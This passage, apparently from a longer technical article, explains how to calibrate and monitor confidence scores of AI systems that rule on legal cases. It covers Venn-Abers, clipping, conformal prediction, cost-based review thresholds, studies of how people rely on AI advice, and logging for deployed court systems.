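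Their alternative, the Venn-Abers method, runs the isotonic fit twice for each new case, once counting it as a violation and once as a non-violation. Suppose a new case scores higher than all 12 cases on the top step, which were all violations. The new case's step is then 13/13, or 1, if it counts as a violation and 12/13, or 0.923, if it doesn't. The method reports both numbers, and the gap between them shows how much one more case could change the answer. With 120 cases on the step instead of 12, the lower number would be 0.992.

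If a system needs a single score, Vovk and Petej combine the two as

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁),

where p₁ is the result with the violation and p₀ the result without it. In the example, that gives 13/14, or 0.929, and the formula can never give exactly 0 or 1. They also prove that one of the two numbers is perfectly calibrated if all the cases are independent and come from the same source. But which one it is depends on how the new case ends, so the theorem is useful only when the numbers are close together.

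| Method | What it fits | Calibration cases needed | Exact 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One number | Fewest, but some must be errors | Only if the raw score was 0 or 1 |
| Platt | Two numbers | Few | Only if the raw score was 0 or 1 |
| Isotonic | A staircase | More than about 1,000 | Yes |
| Venn-Abers | Two staircases per case | Enough to bring the two numbers together | Not in the combined score |

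*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), the largest recent comparison, applied five methods to 21 classifiers. On average, Venn-Abers cut the log loss by 14.2% and Platt scaling cut it by 9.8%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly. But Platt scaling helped in only half of the tests, and several of the strongest classifiers did better without any correction. Correction may have hurt partly because setting cases aside for calibration left fewer for training. The data were tables of figures, not legal texts, so a developer should compare the corrected scores with the raw ones before adopting any method.

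### Why clipping is not a repair

Clipping is quick, and it makes the log score look much better. In the earlier set of 90 rulings, clipping at 0.99 lowers the log score from infinity to 0.63, but it lowers the Brier score only from 0.170 to 0.169 and the expected calibration error only from 0.100 to 0.096. The system still assigns 99% confidence to rulings that are right 85% of the time.

Clipping also removes evidence. If a program replaces the 0.000 scores in 96% of Saka's cases with 0.01, the system still rules out a violation in nearly every case, but a search for zeros finds nothing. Missing values also become ordinary-looking scores of 0.01. Clipping makes sense only as a last safeguard, after the developer has found the cause of the extreme scores, and the log should keep the unclipped scores.

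### Why better calibration may not help with review

Any correction that keeps the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, although isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties.

Shifting every case's log-odds by the same amount can still change which cases look uncertain. Suppose a system gives one case a 90% chance of a violation and another 15%, so it is 90% confident in the first verdict and 85% confident in the second. Lowering both log-odds by 1 changes those chances to 77% and 6%. The first case still has the higher chance of a violation, but the system is now more confident about the second (94%) than the first (77%).

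In selective prediction, the system decides only the cases where its confidence passes a threshold. For this to work, correct rulings must receive higher confidence than wrong ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that good calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for this ranking. For example, a system that gives every ruling the same confidence can be calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct rulings from its wrong ones.

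In an October 2026 experiment, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested a small model that grades other models' answers, mostly by picking the best of two or four. The model's expected calibration error on six benchmarks was between 0.235 and 0.402. A single temperature of 20.1 reduced it to between 0.032 and 0.062. At that temperature, a score of 0.99 for one of two answers becomes 0.56, which is appropriate because the model was hardly better than guessing.

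Nandakishore then looked for a confidence threshold above which at most 10% of the answers would be wrong. Three methods of setting one all failed on five of the six benchmarks. When the small model passed its less confident answers to a stronger model, it had to pass on 92% to 100% of its answers to keep nearly all of the stronger model's accuracy. On the benchmark for spotting false statements, the small model gave the same answer every time. Its calibration error still fell from 0.255 to 0.060, because it reported about 58% confidence in an answer that was right 58% of the time.

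### The review threshold

If the scores are calibrated and do separate right rulings from wrong ones, the threshold follows from two costs. Let s be the confidence in the verdict. Deciding automatically has an expected cost of (1 − s) × the cost of a wrong ruling, and sending the case to a person has the cost of a review. Automatic decision is cheaper when

s > 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong ruling).

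If a wrong ruling is 50 times as bad as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. Saka gives the same derivation and notes that the two verdicts need different thresholds if their errors are not equally bad. If wrongly denying a violation is 100 times as bad as a review and wrongly finding one is 20 times as bad, the thresholds are 0.99 for "no violation" and 0.95 for "violation".

The formula assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get 5% of these cases wrong, the expected cost of a review is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5, and the threshold drops to 0.93. The formula also assumes that the scores are calibrated. In the temperature example, applying a threshold of 0.98 to the raw scores accepts the 110 rulings at 0.99 without review. Ten of those are wrong and cost 500 in total, while reviewing all 110 would have cost 110. After the correction, all 110 go to a person.

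Setting a threshold for review also requires someone to decide how serious a wrong ruling is, and people don't agree on how to measure the harm of a month in jail. The law may already determine which rulings a person must review. In England and Wales, a judge must check every output, so a threshold could at most be used to choose which outputs get a second, closer reading.

### Conformal prediction

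Conformal prediction replaces the single verdict with a set of outcomes that should contain the true one in, say, 90% of cases. In the simplest version, the developer takes 99 past cases and, for each, subtracts the probability the system gave the actual outcome from 1. The 90th smallest result becomes the limit. If the limit is 0.75, the set for a new case includes every outcome with a probability of at least 0.25. When the system gives a violation a probability of 60%, the set therefore contains both outcomes, and a person reviews the case. At 90%, the set contains only "violation".

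The method works because the new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores produce many sets that contain both outcomes. The method requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new statute or a change in the kind of case that reaches the court breaks that assumption.

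Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that people often misread the coverage guarantee as applying to the individual case. The guarantee is an average over all cases, and coverage for some kinds of case can be well below it. When there are only two possible outcomes, a prediction set that contains both cannot be wrong, so all the errors fall on the sets with only one. For example, if coverage is 90% across 1,000 cases and 500 of the sets contain both outcomes, all 100 errors are among the other 500. A court that decides those 500 cases automatically gets 20% of them wrong.

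### Saka's review results

Saka had this problem with an untuned conformal system on the 1,000 Strasbourg cases. At the 95% setting, only 3.8% of all cases were both decided automatically and wrong, which is within the guaranteed 5% limit. But the system decided only 29% of the cases, so about 14% of its automatic rulings were wrong.

The tuned version drops Dempster–Shafer combination, damps the paragraph scores, recalibrates them and sets separate thresholds for the two verdicts. It decided only 14% of the cases, but was right in 96.8% of those. The table also lists a penalty for each policy, counting 1 for each review and 50 for each wrong ruling, and assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

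| Policy | Decided automatically | Right among those | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | 0% | – | 1,000 |
| Tuned system | 14% | 96.8% | about 1,080 |
| Untuned system | 29% | 85.9% | about 2,760 |
| Always answer "violation" | 100% | 89.8% | 5,100 |

A program that always answers "violation" was more accurate across all the cases than the untuned system was on the cases it chose. The tuned system, on its own chosen cases, beat that program by seven points. Saka does not give the share of violations among those cases, so it is unclear how much skill this took. If nearly all of them were violations, the system mainly found a group in which violations were even more common than in the full set. The guarantee also failed too often for "no violation", the rare verdict.

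At these prices, the tuned system costs slightly more than having a person review every ruling, because 3.2% of its automatic rulings are wrong and the break-even rate is 2%. It saves money only if a wrong ruling costs less than about 31 reviews.

Saka also argues that the combination formulas make a language model safer, but they caught more errors mainly by sending more cases to review. On the balanced sample of 200 cases, they raised the share of Claude Opus 4.8's errors that went to a person from 69% to 87%, but cut the share of cases decided automatically from 51% to 22%. Dividing the errors by the cases decided automatically gives an error rate of about 22% with the formulas and 14% without them.

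### What reviewers do with the scores

Review removes errors only if the reviewer notices them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were told that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, the participants were right only 49.8% of the time, so they evidently rejected much good advice. Explanations of the answers made them more confident but no more accurate.

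Showing uncertainty does not reliably fix this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, but explaining its uncertainty did not change their average confidence, which was 5.78 out of 7 with or without the explanation. Nurse schedulers in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) became less confident when they saw how uncertain a forecast was, but their confidence was unrelated to how well they did the task. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people received advice on moves in a board game. Hedged advice seemed 24.9 points less confident than unhedged advice, but both led to equally good decisions.

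*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) recruited 600 people for classification tasks and found that they were more accurate with conformal sets than with no help or with sets of a fixed size. The benefit may not carry over to a verdict with two outcomes, where a set containing both shows only that the system is unsure. The sets also made people perform worse on groups for which the model performed poorly.

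None of these experiments tested judges. The one closest to a courtroom is Daish, Dix and colleagues' *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), in which 48 people without legal training made parole decisions. Warnings about possible ethnic bias in the AI advice made their decisions fairer than decisions without AI, but the experiment did not vary a confidence score.

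A court can measure how the system's verdict and score affect its own reviewers by asking them to record a provisional ruling before they see either, then counting how often they change it and how often the change is right. It can also give reviewers, without telling them, some high-confidence cases that the system is known to have got wrong. If they approve most of those, the threshold calculation has to include their error rate. Agreement alone is a poor measure. ICE officers, for example, agreed almost every time with a tool that had stopped recommending release.

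### Monitoring

Once the system is in use, every output needs a record that allows someone to reconstruct it:

- the raw score with all its digits, the corrected score, and a status such as "scored" or "failed"
- the versions of the model, prompt, software, correction and threshold
- the system's full answer and any scores for parts of the file
- the reviewer's ruling before and after seeing the score
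- the court's final decision and the date it became known.

These records may also have legal value. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes that courts judge what a company knew partly by the tested reliability of its AI systems, with calibration error as part of the evidence. Under that proposal, skipping the tests would itself count against the company. No court is reported to have adopted it.

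Alarms on the scores work immediately, but alarms on calibration must wait for court rulings, which can take years. Suppose a system scores 400 cases a week and normally gives an exact 0 in 0.5% of them, or about two a week. Seven or more zeros in a week would occur by chance only about once in four years, so seven is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. The same calculation works for empty fields, scores above 0.99 and the most common single value. The program should count all of these before any clipping or recalibration. A sudden fall in a count is also worth checking, because a new default score of 0.5 would make all the zeros disappear.

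As outcomes arrive, the tester can set an alarm for too many errors among high-confidence rulings. For example, the alarm could go off at four or more errors in 100 rulings scored 0.99, since there is only about a 2% chance of that many if the scores are calibrated. If the system decides some cases automatically, a person must still review a random sample of them, or nobody will learn how often the system gets them wrong.

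A change of model or prompt requires a new test, even if the vendor calls it minor. The tester can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, including one with its score removed and one with a duplicated paragraph, and compare the scores case by case. The tester also has to refit the correction, because a temperature of 2 that suited the old version may make a better-calibrated new one far too cautious.

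A change of statute is harder to handle because the stored cases now have the wrong reference answers. India's 2018 amendment on specific performance would have made many older judgments useless for testing the new rule. Until courts have applied a new provision often enough, every case under it should go to a person. To support a threshold of 0.98, the tester would need 149 rulings under the new law with no errors.
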